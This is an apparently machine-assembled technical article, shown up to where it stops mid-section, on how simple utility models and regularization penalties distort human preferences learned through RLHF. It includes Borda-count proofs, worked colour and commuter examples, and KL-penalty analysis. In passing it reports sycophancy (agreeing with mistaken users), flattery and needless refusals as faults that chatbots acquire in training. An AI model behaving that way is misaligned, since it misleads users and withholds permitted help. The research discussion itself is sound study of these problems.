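# How much regularization toward simple utility models distorts learned human preferences

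## What it means to favour a simple utility model

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for options a person prefers. Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so researchers estimate them from people's choices. Economists have long done this with decisions about travel, housing and purchases. AI developers use people's comparisons of a language model's answers to fit a reward model, which is a function that scores answers. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

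In both fields the fitted function is usually much simpler than the preferences of the people who produced the data. It may represent a whole population, depend on only a handful of attributes, or have coefficients that the fitting procedure holds close to zero. This simplicity is useful because choices are noisy and data are limited, and a very flexible function will fit the noise along with the preferences. But people's wants can be complicated or conflicting, and they vary from person to person, so a simple function can also misrepresent them. How badly it does so depends on the kind of simplicity and on what the function is used for.

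### From utilities to choice probabilities

People are not perfectly consistent, and an analyst never sees everything that influences their choices. The random utility model allows for both by adding a random term to the utility of each option, and the person picks the option with the highest total. In *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, a standard textbook, Train writes this total as U = V + ε, where V is the part the researcher can compute from observed attributes and ε is the part the researcher cannot see.

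Take a commuter who can go to work by train or by bus. Suppose that V falls by 0.05 for each minute of travel and by 0.5 for each dollar of fare. A train ride of 20 minutes for 4 dollars then has V = −1 − 2 = −3, and a bus ride of 50 minutes for 3 dollars has V = −2.5 − 1.5 = −4. The train leads by 1. The commuter takes it unless the random terms favour the bus by more than that, and how often this happens depends on their distribution. If the difference between the two random terms follows the logistic distribution (a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal), the answer is a short formula:

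P(train) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(train) − V(bus))))

A utility gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or a 73% chance of taking the train. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%.

This is the logit model for two options, also called the Bradley-Terry model after two statisticians who used it in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons. With more options, the probability of choosing option i is exp(V(i)) divided by the sum of exp(V(j)) over all options j. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this formula follows if the random terms are independent and each has a standard Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve. The difference between two such terms has a logistic distribution.

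Utility in this model has no natural level or scale. Adding 10 to the utility of both train and bus does not change the predicted probabilities, because only the gap enters the formula. The scale is set by the noise, so a coefficient of 0.05 per minute means 0.05 relative to a random term of fixed size. People's choices therefore follow the listed attributes closely when the coefficients are large and look nearly random when they are small. Shrinking every coefficient towards zero also moves every predicted probability towards an even split.

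According to Train, the early choice models took this form because researchers could solve the formulas by hand, but the restrictions that made this possible can make a model unrealistic in many situations.

### Training a reward model is fitting a logit

In the usual set-up for RLHF, an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgments. Asked who the South African president is, one language model answered Jacob Zuma and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that the information might be out of date. The annotator preferred the second answer.

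The reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The probability that an annotator prefers response w to response l is then

P(w over l) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, w) − r(x, l))))

which is the commuter's formula with r in place of V. Developers look for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. This is maximum likelihood, the ordinary way to fit a logit, and it amounts to minimizing the sum of −log P over all comparisons. A reward model that places the preferred response ahead by 1 incurs a loss of 0.31 on that comparison; one that places it behind by 1 incurs a loss of 1.31.

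The match is closest when the score is linear. A typical reward model is a language model with a new last layer, which computes a weighted sum of a long list of numbers summarizing the text. Liu and colleagues show that fitting those weights is a logistic regression on the difference between the two summaries, just as the commuter model is a logistic regression on differences in minutes and fares. The summaries hold 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 model and 12,288 in GPT-3. Developers usually train the rest of the network together with the last layer, so the attributes are learned from the data, whereas a transport economist picks them by hand, but the estimation problem is the same. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the reward-learning formula a binary logit and traces it to the work of the economist Daniel McFadden in the 1970s. Findings about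 how logit models misrepresent commuters and shoppers are therefore relevant to reward models too, allowing for the difference in data.

### Four hard constraints and a penalty

Analysts keep a utility model simple in five ways, and they often combine several.

The simplest way to favour a simple utility model is to fit one utility function for everybody, as standard reward models do. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers compress all annotators' judgments into a single score and treat conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions that would justify this: every response has one fixed utility, each annotator perceives it with a personal error, and the differences between those errors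 follow the logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, an annotator who wants short answers and another who wants long ones differ only by chance. If such people really do disagree, the fitted scores can amount to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its pairwise wins across all voters. Fitting one utility function does no harm when there is only one chooser. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), for example, estimates the preferences of a single language model, and a plain logit suffices for that.

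An analyst who does let people differ still has to limit how they differ. In a latent class model the population consists of a small number of unobserved types, each with its own coefficients. Write L(i | β) for the logit probability that a person with coefficients β picks option i. If type k has coefficients β(k) and makes up a share s(k) of the population, then

P(i) = s(1) × L(i | β(1)) + … + s(K) × L(i | β(K))

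A mixed logit replaces the short list of types with an estimated distribution of coefficients g(β), usually a continuous one such as the normal:

P(i) = ∫ L(i | β) g(β) dβ

The analyst estimates the mean and spread of g instead of one fixed value for each coefficient. Economists call the differences between people taste heterogeneity. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that under mild conditions, models of this kind can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. The theorem does not establish which distribution to use or how many terms to include, and they expected any specification used in practice to miss features of the true utility. However, they took earlier simulations to show that a few classes or a few random dimensions can capture quite complex patterns. Still, using three types or one bell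 curve restricts the model, and a single bell curve cannot represent a population split into two opposed camps.

The utility of the commuter above is also a linear sum of a few attributes. The fiftieth minute lowers utility as much as the fifth, and comfort does not count. Such a function cannot represent a threshold ("never more than an hour") or preferences that depend on each other, such as wanting a seat only on a long ride, unless the analyst adds terms for them. Some early work on learning rewards from comparisons used the same linear form. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead trained neural networks on people's comparisons of short clips from Atari games and simulated robots. Present-day reward models mostly lack the linear restriction.

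Researchers have mostly kept another simplifying assumption, that each option has a single score with logistic noise. This assumption concerns how each person chooses, so it can fail even for one person. If each option has one score and only differences matter, preferences cannot run in a circle: if A beats B and B beats C, each more than half the time, A must also beat C more than half the time. Assuming independent noise also leads to wrong predictions when some options are similar. In a textbook example, the bus company paints half its buses red and leaves the rest blue, and the analyst now lists three options. The commuter's habits should hardly change, yet the logit formula lowers the train's share from 73% to exp(1) / (exp(1) + 2), or 58%. The random terms for the two buses are correlated because the buses share whatever the commuter likes or dislikes about buses. *Learning Correlated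 Reward Models* (2025) notes that with such correlation, the logit cannot correctly predict what people would do under changed circumstances. Analysts can loosen the noise assumption. Sun and colleagues derive a version with normal errors, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that the human answers at random, since people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is obviously better.

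The remaining way is a penalty on the coefficients. Here the analyst leaves the family of functions as rich as it was and adds a charge for complexity to the loss:

total loss = −(log-likelihood of the choices) + λ × (size of the coefficients)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and a value of zero means no penalty. An L2 penalty measures size by the sum of the squared coefficients and shrinks them all. An L1 penalty uses the sum of their absolute values and sets some of them to exactly zero, which drops those attributes from the model. Early stopping, which means halting the fitting before the loss reaches its minimum, keeps the coefficients closer to their starting values. A Bayesian prior that favours small values also shrinks the coefficients, and *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) describes the L2 penalty as in effect a Gaussian prior on the parameters.

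*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that rewards are typically learned by minimizing a loss plus a regularization term. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used an L2 penalty and adjusted its strength to keep the loss on unseen comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. In some tasks they also applied dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most reward models now have no regularization beyond the standard loss. Developers do commonly pass through the data only once to avoid overfitting, which is a form of early stopping.

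From here on, "regularization" has its narrow sense and refers only to the penalty and its variants. One utility for everybody, few types, few attributes and a single noisy score are hard constraints, which serve the same purpose but exclude some functions outright. A penalty disfavours complex functions but still allows them to be learned if the evidence is strong enough.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for a soft preference for simplicity across machine learning. To illustrate it, he fitted three polynomials to problems of varying complexity, using training sets of many sizes. One polynomial was of order 2, one was of order 15, and one was of order 15 with a penalty that rises with the order of each term. The penalized polynomial did as well as or better than the other two at every sample size, behaving like the order-2 polynomial when data was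 scarce and like the unpenalized order-15 one when data was plentiful. The design of the penalty mattered. Wilson points out that the usual L2 penalty, which treats all coefficients alike, reflects a poor guess about which functions are likely to have produced the data. These curve-fitting results don't show whether small coefficients are a good guess about human tastes, which has to be tested empirically.

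### The penalty on the trained model

RLHF contains another penalty, and much of the literature means this one when it speaks of regularization. Once the reward model exists, developers train the language model, called the policy at this stage, to earn high scores. They subtract a charge for straying from the reference policy, the model from which training starts:

objective = average reward − λ(KL) × divergence from the reference policy

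KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The KL penalty restrains the language model's use of the learned utility function but doesn't change the function itself. It can limit the damage from a faulty reward model because the policy has less freedom to exploit the faults. This distinction between the function and its use is less clear in direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model and learns from the comparisons in a single step. Rawat shows how the strength of the KL penalty then enters the formula that converts the policy's probabilities into implied rewards.

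### Errors that more data removes and errors that it does not

A regularization penalty makes estimates vary less from sample to sample (lower variance) but makes them wrong on average (higher bias).

Suppose that people choose A over B 80% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of 1.39, and an analyst collects ten choices. In about one such sample in nine, all ten choices will be for A, and the unpenalized estimate of the gap will be infinite. Adding a penalty of half the squared gap to the total loss reduces the estimate to 1.63, a choice probability of 84%. But in the more typical sample with eight choices for A, the unpenalized estimate is exactly right, and the penalty lowers it to 0.90, or 71%. With 800 choices for A out of 1,000, the same penalty gives 1.38, so the bias nearly disappears because the penalty stays fixed as the evidence grows. If the analyst instead adds a penalty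 of fixed strength to the average loss per choice, collecting more choices does not remove the bias.

Estimation error comes from having a finite sample, and it is a serious problem for reward models. Sun and colleagues observe that a dataset of N responses typically holds only N/2 comparisons, because each response is compared only once. By contrast, they cite a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots on more than 1.7 million comparisons. Hard constraints also reduce estimation error, since a model with fewer free parameters needs less data to estimate them.

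A model is misspecified when no member of the fitted family matches how people really choose. More data then makes the estimate converge on the best-fitting approximation, called the pseudo-true value, which is still the wrong function. If half the population prefers A to B by a utility gap of 2 and the other half prefers B to A by the same gap, members of the first group choose A 88% of the time and members of the second 12%. Choices split evenly overall, so a single utility function settles on a gap of 0, however much data is added. A latent class model with two types can represent this population, and fitting it can recover both groups' preferences if the data include several choices from each person. With only one choice between A and B per person, the data would look exactly as if everyone were indifferent.

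In practice the two kinds of error occur together and are hard to separate. Lambert lists both as possible causes of familiar faults in early chatbots, such as flattery and needless refusals, but calls it an open question which errors cause which faults.

### Four things that can be distorted

A fitted utility function can be a good approximation for one use and a bad one for another, so it matters which quantity a study measures.

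The most common measure is how well the fitted function predicts single choices that analysts held out before fitting. A closer fit to the other data doesn't guarantee better predictions of these held-out choices. For reward models, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy as the share of response pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the true reward. For the two camps described above, the single utility function matches the population's even split exactly but predicts each person's choice no better than chance.

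Economists more often want average valuations. Willingness to pay is the value of an attribute in money, calculated by dividing its coefficient by the size of the price coefficient. The commuter loses 0.05 units of utility per minute and 0.5 per dollar, so a minute saved is worth 10 cents and an hour 6 dollars. Regularization that shrinks both coefficients by the same factor leaves this ratio unchanged, but uneven shrinkage changes it. A related quantity is the elasticity, the percentage change in demand for a one per cent change in a price. The average utility gap between the two camps is 0, and the single function happens to recover it. But if half the people were indifferent and the other half preferred A by 4, the average gap would be 2, the population would choose A 74% of the time, and a single logit would estimate the gap as 1.05.

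The spread of tastes is the variance of a coefficient across people, or the shares of the different types. A model with one utility function for everyone sets this spread to zero by construction. A mixed logit or latent class model estimates it, but only within the shape the analyst allows. The spread matters for working out who gains and who loses from a decision, even when the averages are correct.

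The last quantity is the option selected when someone optimizes the learned utility. For a forecaster, errors matter in proportion to how often people meet the options affected, but an optimizer selects the highest-scoring option, so errors at the top of the ranking matter much more. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for RLHF in the ideal case, where training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(βr). Here r is the response's reward, and β is larger when the KL penalty is weaker. A reward gap of 0.1 changes the odds between two responses by about 10% at β = 1 but by a factor of 148 at β = 50, where a small error in the reward model can make the choice between them nearly certain.

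Accuracy on pairs does not determine this outcome. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good results from RLHF. Razin and colleagues proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the language model is likely to produce. This matters for penalties that shrink scores. Halving every score preserves the rankings, and therefore the accuracy, but cuts the variance to a quarter. Developers often rescale rewards before training, which undoes this effect but does not help the two camps. Their single utility function scores A and B equally, and whichever option the optimizer selects for everyone, half the population gets the one it would have chosen 12% of the time.

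## Proofs about fitting one utility function to people who disagree

For the two opposed camps above, the best a single utility function could do was score the options as tied. With three or more options, it can do worse by ranking first an option that most people would vote against. The ranking is predictable, because a logit model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons orders the options exactly as a known voting rule would.

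### The Borda theorem

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, their term for anything that influences a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and, if developers merge data collected under different instructions, the instruction the annotator followed. Their theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options appears equally often, and a reward that can take any value for each option separately.

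Let p(a, c) be the share of people who prefer option a to option c. The Borda count of a is the sum of p(a, c) over every other option c. Dividing it by the number of other options gives the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers a to a randomly chosen alternative. According to the theorem, the Bradley-Terry fit assigns a higher reward to a than to b exactly when a has the higher Borda count.

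The proof starts from the condition that holds where the loss is smallest. There, a small change in any reward r(a) no longer lowers the loss, and working out the slope gives

Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(c)))) + λ × r(a) = Σ p(a, c)

where both sums run over the rivals c. The penalty is half the sum of the squared rewards times λ. The first sum is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right-hand side is the number a really gets, which is its Borda count. An unpenalized fit therefore reproduces every option's total of wins, even if it is wrong about each separate pair.

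Now add one half to both sides. One half is also the chance the formula gives an option against itself, so the sum on the left now runs over all options, a included. This makes the left-hand side the same function for every option:

G(t) = λ × t + Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − r(c)))), summed over all options c

The options differ only in the reward t at which G is evaluated. Since G increases with t, an option with more wins on the right-hand side must have a higher reward on the left, so ranking by reward gives the same order as ranking by Borda count.

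This argument does not depend on the size of λ. Siththaranjan and colleagues state as a corollary that an L2 penalty on freely varying rewards leaves the Borda ranking unchanged. The penalty also ensures that the loss has exactly one minimum. Without it, if everybody prefers one option to all the others, that option's reward grows without limit and the loss has no minimum. The corollary requires even sampling of pairs, because with uneven data G differs from option to option and a penalty can change the order.

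### Five people and three colours

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give a small example in which the Borda ranking goes against the majority. Five people rank three colours: two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

All five people prefer red to green and two prefer red to blue, so red has 7 wins. Three people prefer blue to red and three prefer blue to green, which gives blue 6 wins. Green has only 2 wins, both against blue. Red therefore has the highest Borda count, even though a majority prefers blue to each of the other colours. An option that wins a majority against every rival is called a Condorcet winner. Blue also meets a stronger condition, because most of the group rank it first.

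With all pairs compared equally often, the fitted rewards are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. They reproduce the totals of wins and get every pair wrong:

| Pair | Share of people | Fit, no penalty | Fit, λ = 0.5 | Fit, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue over red | 60% | 42% | 46% | 49% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% | 69% | 54% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% | 66% | 53% |

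The loss here is the average over the five people, summed over the three pairs. The rewards shrink to 0.82, 0.66 and 0 when λ is 0.5, and to 0.17, 0.14 and 0 when λ is 5. Red stays ahead at every penalty strength. As the penalty grows, the predicted chance of blue beating red moves towards the true 60%, but it can never pass 50%. The shared utility function causes the error in this example, and the penalty only weakens the mistaken preference for red. A model with two types of person could represent the group without error.

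The order also depends on which options are on the list. Without green, the fit puts blue ahead of red by 0.41, which matches the 60% exactly. Adding green, which no one likes best, reverses the order of blue and red, even though no one's preference between them has changed. Social choice theorists, who study voting rules, call this a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues checked that the effect also occurs in actual training. They simulated 2,048 comparisons from such a population, fitted a reward model to them and used it to train Gemma 2, a two-billion-parameter language model, to name a favourite colour. The trained model answered red with a probability close to 1. When they removed green from the data, it almost always answered blue. In a third population, the majority preferences formed a cycle and all three Borda counts were equal. There the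 model answered green every time, presumably because of some accident of training. These are toy populations, and probabilities this extreme require a KL penalty too weak to matter. But the results confirm that the theorem, which assumes unlimited data and a perfect optimizer, also describes an ordinary training run on a finite sample.

### The case for red

It isn't obvious that blue should win. Red is the first or second choice of all five people, while blue is the last choice of two. A randomly chosen person prefers red to a random other colour 70% of the time, compared with 60% for blue. A developer who has to give everyone the same answer may well want one that few people mind, and Borda count favours such options.

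Red can also have the highest average utility. Suppose each person values their first choice at 2, their second at 1 and their last at 0. Red then averages 1.4, blue 1.2 and green 0.4. Borda count agrees with average utility if each step down a person's ranking lowers their utility by the same amount. But if the three people who like blue best value it at 10 instead, blue's average rises to 6, while the comparisons stay the same and so do the fitted rewards.

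Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem using comparisons alone. Suppose option A is worth 0 to everyone. Option B might be worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, averaging 1, or it might be worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, averaging −1. Half the people choose B in either case. In their model, a person always picks the option they like better, so strong and weak preferences produce the same data.

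The fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context only adds a random error to each option's utility, and the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every option. This holds for all usual error distributions. These conditions are close to the assumption that justifies using a single reward model.

When people differ systematically, the fit discounts strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count equals its average percentile, meaning its position within each person's own scale of utilities, averaged across people. Someone who loves an option can therefore raise it no higher than the top of their own scale. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students.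 The fitted reward model learns to omit the grant, so the minority miss information they may need to afford college, while the majority only avoid a minor nuisance. The researchers also warn that a system giving full weight to intense preferences would favour whoever holds the most extreme ones.

Majority rule and average utility can agree on a ranking that differs from the fitted utility function's. In another of their examples, option a is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, option b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and option c is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. Majorities give the same order: 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 90% prefer b to c. But b has the highest Borda count, because it beats c by such a large margin, and a reward model would put it first. The defence of Borda here rests on b being the safer choice, since a is worth nothing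 to 40% of people.

Borda count is also practical because an analyst can compute it from pairwise shares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among voting rules that award points by position in each voter's ranking, only Borda and its rescaled versions have this property, though rules of another kind, which count majority victories, also need only pairwise data. But under Borda, voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three who like blue best falsely ranked red last, reporting blue, green, red, then blue would have 6 wins, green 5 and red 4.

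So whether the fit distorts the group's preferences depends partly on what a developer wants from a group decision, but its errors about individual pairs don't. The model predicts that 42% prefer blue to red when 60% do, so its forecast of that choice is 18 percentage points too low, whichever colour should win. The dependence on green is also hard to defend for language models, because the alternatives are whatever responses the developers happened to sample.

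### Rewards that are linear in a few features

Borda count respects unanimity. If everybody prefers a to b, then anyone who prefers b to some third option also prefers a to it, so a must have more wins than b. Voting theorists call this property Pareto optimality and treat it as a minimum requirement. A fitted utility function can violate it when the rewards cannot vary independently.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. Each person's utility function has the same form, so the model could fit any one person perfectly. They prove that fitting by Bradley-Terry, or by any of a wide class of similar loss functions, can violate Pareto optimality. It can also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the method to return a ranking that matches the majority's preference on every pair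 whenever the model can produce one.

Suppose the two features in their construction are an answer's length and its accuracy. Answer A has length 2 and accuracy 1, B has length 1 and accuracy 1, and C scores 0 on both. Three quarters of the people value length and accuracy equally, so they rank the answers A, B, C. The other quarter want short answers and do not care about accuracy, so they rank them C, B, A. People therefore split 75 to 25 on every pair. The best linear fit has a weight of about 0.76 on length and none on accuracy, because length alone spaces the answers evenly, which fits the equal splits between A and B and between B and C.

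We now add a near copy of each answer. Each copy is slightly shorter than its original, and the copy of C is also more accurate, by twice the amount it is shorter. The majority prefers this copy to C because the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of length, and the minority prefers it because it is shorter. If the changes are small enough, the fitted weights barely move, and the fitted function still rewards length and ignores accuracy. It therefore ranks C above the copy that everyone prefers. It also fails to reproduce the majority's ranking of the six answers, although a linear function could.

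In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain why this happens. When people disagree about a pair, large weights increase the loss because they predict a lopsided vote that the data contradict. Disagreement therefore effectively limits the size of the weights. Within that limit, the weights are fitted mainly to the comparisons that affect the loss most, which are those between options with very different features. C and its copy have nearly identical features, so the comparison between them has almost no influence even though it is unanimous.

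They show that an explicit limit on the weights has the same effect even when there is only one person, and so no disagreement. Here is their example with numbers filled in. Option a has features (1, 0), option b has (−0.1, 0.1) and option c has (0, 0). The person's utility is half the first feature plus the second, so the options have utilities 0.5, 0.05 and 0, and the person ranks them a, b, c. Without a limit, the weights can grow in the right proportions until the model predicts all three comparisons almost perfectly. If the weights must have length 1, the best fit is about 1.00 on the first feature and 0.06 on the second, which ranks c above b. An L2 penalty with λ of about 0.5 gives practically the same weights.

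The corollary that an L2 penalty cannot change a group's ranking depends on each option having its own free reward. If the rewards share weights, the penalty can reverse part of the ranking of even a single, perfectly consistent person.

More flexible models do not remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, given a suitable bound on the parameters. Their counterexample for polynomials needs more options as the degree rises, from 4 for a linear reward to 112 for degree 10. The proofs show that bad cases exist, using options placed to produce them, but do not establish how often such cases occur. Current reward models learn their features along with the weights, so they are further from the setting of the theorems.

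Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that unanimity is also rare among large numbers of raters. They think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles. In that case, a response could earn a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic.

One kind of repair changes the fitting rule. Ge and colleagues first tried using only which option in each pair the majority prefers. That restores majority consistency, but they prove that every linear rule using this information alone violates unanimity in some cases. They then propose a rule that gives each option a point for every rival it beats by majority. The rule considers only rankings that a linear function can produce and that respect all unanimous preferences. It puts the highest-scoring option it can in first place, then does the same for second place, and so on. This rule satisfies both majority consistency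 and unanimity, and a computer can carry it out by solving a series of small linear programs, but it doesn't minimize a loss, as fitting methods usually do. The other kind of repair, from Hollender and Kraiczy, keeps the loss and changes the data. They prove that a linear fit respects unanimity, though it can still violate majority consistency, in an idealized setting where the feature differences between compared options have equal length and point in all directions equally often, and where some further assumptions hold.

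### A tilt that changes sign

Developers often want to know whether a bias among raters, such as sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user who is mistaken), will reach the reward model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) compares two numbers for a given prompt. The tilt is the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. The reward gap is the average fitted reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. Both weight responses by how often the language model produces them before training.

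The tilt and the reward gap are equal if the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, but they can have opposite signs if it does not. In the paper's counterexample, the language model produces two agreeing responses, a and b, with probabilities of 10% and 50%, and two correcting responses, c and d, with probabilities of 30% and 10%. Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time. In the other three mixed pairs they usually prefer the correction, choosing a over c 41% of the time, a over d 13% and b over c 36%. The tilt is +0.316, which favours agreement, and the reward gap is −0.066, which favours correction.

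The two numbers differ because they weight near-unanimous preferences differently. A 98% preference has log-odds of 3.9, enough to outweigh the three milder preferences on the other side. A Bradley-Terry fit matches total wins, as in the Borda proof, so it counts a 98% preference as only 0.98 of a win. Agreeing responses win 48% of the mixed comparisons, so the fit gives them the lower reward.

These numbers could not come from a group of people who each rank the responses consistently. Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% and c to b 64%. A single ranking can satisfy at most two of those three preferences, so the shares for such a group cannot add up to more than 200%, and here they add up to 257%. The example therefore requires people whose judgment of a response depends on which response it is compared with.

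But ordinary disagreement can also reverse the sign. Suppose 88% of raters rank a tactful correction first, an agreeing answer second and a blunt correction last. Another 10% rank the agreeing answer first, the blunt correction second and the tactful one last, and the remaining 2% rank the blunt correction first, the tactful one second and the agreeing answer last. If the language model agrees 50% of the time, corrects tactfully 30% of the time and corrects bluntly 20% of the time, the tilt is +0.24 and the reward gap is −0.12.

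Shapira and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees a positive reward gap. Suppose all the true and fitted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones are off by ε on average. Then the gap is positive whenever the tilt is greater than ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With probabilities between 10% and 90% and an average error of 2 percentage points, a tilt of more than 0.22 is enough. In the counterexample, the average error is about 17 points and one probability is 98%, so the guarantee would require a tilt of nearly 9. A strong bias among raters therefore carries over to a model that fits reasonably well, but there is no such guarantee when the bias is mild and the model fits badly.

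### What the penalty on the trained model changes

All of these results concern the reward model. In the standard method, the KL penalty that developers apply when training the language model does not undo any of the harm. Under the exp(βr) formula for ideal training, where β is 1 / λ(KL), a response with a higher reward always gains relative to one with a lower reward. If the reference policy names the three colours equally often, a penalty strength of 1 gives red 51%, blue 38% and green 11%. A strength of 0.1 gives red about 95% and blue nearly all the rest. Blue does not lead at any strength unless the reference policy already favoured it.

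*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that the Borda rule still fails key axioms of social choice when combined with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. It also proves that the penalty improves the axiomatic properties of a rival method, the von Neumann winner, and therefore recommends algorithms of that kind.

The von Neumann winner, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery, is a probability distribution over options. A randomly chosen person prefers a draw from it to any rival option at least half the time, counting ties as half. If one option beats every other by majority, it gets all the probability, so the answer for the five people is blue, with or without green on the list. If the majorities among three options form a symmetrical cycle, each option gets a third. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a second copy of Gemma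 2 with an algorithm of this type, and it produced approximately these results.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows how the penalty enters. The method does without a score for each response. It learns the probability that people prefer one response to another, and looks for a policy that no other policy beats. With the penalty, the contest between a policy π and a rival π′ becomes

regularized win rate = win rate of π over π′ − τ × KL(π, reference) + τ × KL(π′, reference)

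so each side pays for its own distance from the reference. For the five people and an even-handed reference policy, a strength τ of 0.1 leads to blue about 64% of the time, red 31% and green 5%. The majority's favourite stays in front and the minority's gets a share. But this holds only while the penalty is fairly weak. Once τ exceeds about 0.43, red overtakes blue. Under a strong penalty, both policies stay so close to the reference that each colour is in effect competing against a random colour, and that is the contest Borda count scores. An improvement in axiomatic properties is therefore no assurance that the majority's favourite leads at every strength.

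The penalty on the standard method also determines how far a majority's view crowds out everyone else's. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work this out for two responses. If a share p of people prefers the first, the fitted reward gap is the log-odds of p. Dividing the gap by λ(KL) and exponentiating gives

odds of the first response = reference odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/λ(KL))

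If the reference policy gives both responses equally often and the strength is 1, the trained model gives the first response as often as people prefer it. But developers typically use strengths between 0.01 and 0.1, which raise the odds to a power between 10 and 100. An 80% majority has odds of 4 to 1, and 4 to the 10th power is about a million, so at a strength of 0.1 the trained model gives the majority's response 99.9999% of the time. The reward model is exactly right about this pair, so the optimization alone distorts the spread of opinion.

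Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, because one number, its strength, controls both how closely the model follows the reference policy and how varied its answers are. Raising the strength to 1 would restore the population's proportions but keep the model close to the reference policy. They split the penalty into two terms, one that rewards varied output and one that keeps responses plausible under the reference policy. Setting the first term's strength to 1 reproduces the population's shares, adjusted for the reference policy's tendencies.

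In their experiments, however, quality began to fall before the model reached full proportionality, and a middle setting worked best. They suggest that noise is one reason. In the dataset they used, raters disagree on 37% of pairs, and researchers attribute much of that to random error. If a 20% minority consists of slips, overweighting the majority helps because a model that ignores the minority filters out mistakes. But the pooled shares would be identical if the minority wanted something else, and the same model would then be ignoring real preferences.

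*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* explicitly requires proportionality. Its method infers which mixtures of groups could have produced the pairwise comparisons, then builds a policy that represents the groups in proportion to their size while respecting unanimity. An adjustable setting moves the policy from proportional shares towards the Condorcet winner. For the five people, strict proportionality would mean answering blue 60% of the time and red 40%, matching the share of the group that favours each colour. Pairwise shares generally narrow the possible mixtures to a range that fits the data equally well, and the method has to work with that range.

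## Proofs about penalties and about simplicity as a guide to preferences

An L2 penalty can reverse part of a ranking when options share attributes, because it shrinks some weights more than others. The weights on attributes that rarely vary in the data shrink most. This holds exactly for linear regression with uncorrelated attributes.

### A penalty that reverses two weights

Suppose travellers see pairs of journeys and rate on a numerical scale how much better one is than the other. Saving a dollar is worth 1 point to them, and step-free access to the platform is worth 2. In 900 pairs the fares differ by a dollar and access is the same. In another 30, only access differs.

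Ridge regression is linear regression with an L2 penalty. It minimizes half the sum of squared errors plus λ/2 times the sum of squared weights. No pair varies both attributes, so each weight can be estimated separately. If an attribute with true weight w varies in n comparisons, then, leaving sampling noise aside, the loss is smallest where

n × (w − estimate) = λ × estimate

which rearranges to

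estimate = w × n / (n + λ)

A penalty of 60 shrinks the fare weight from 1 to 1 × 900/960 = 0.94 and the access weight from 2 to 2 × 30/90 = 0.67. The estimated willingness to pay for access, which is the access weight divided by the fare weight, falls from 2 dollars to 71 cents.

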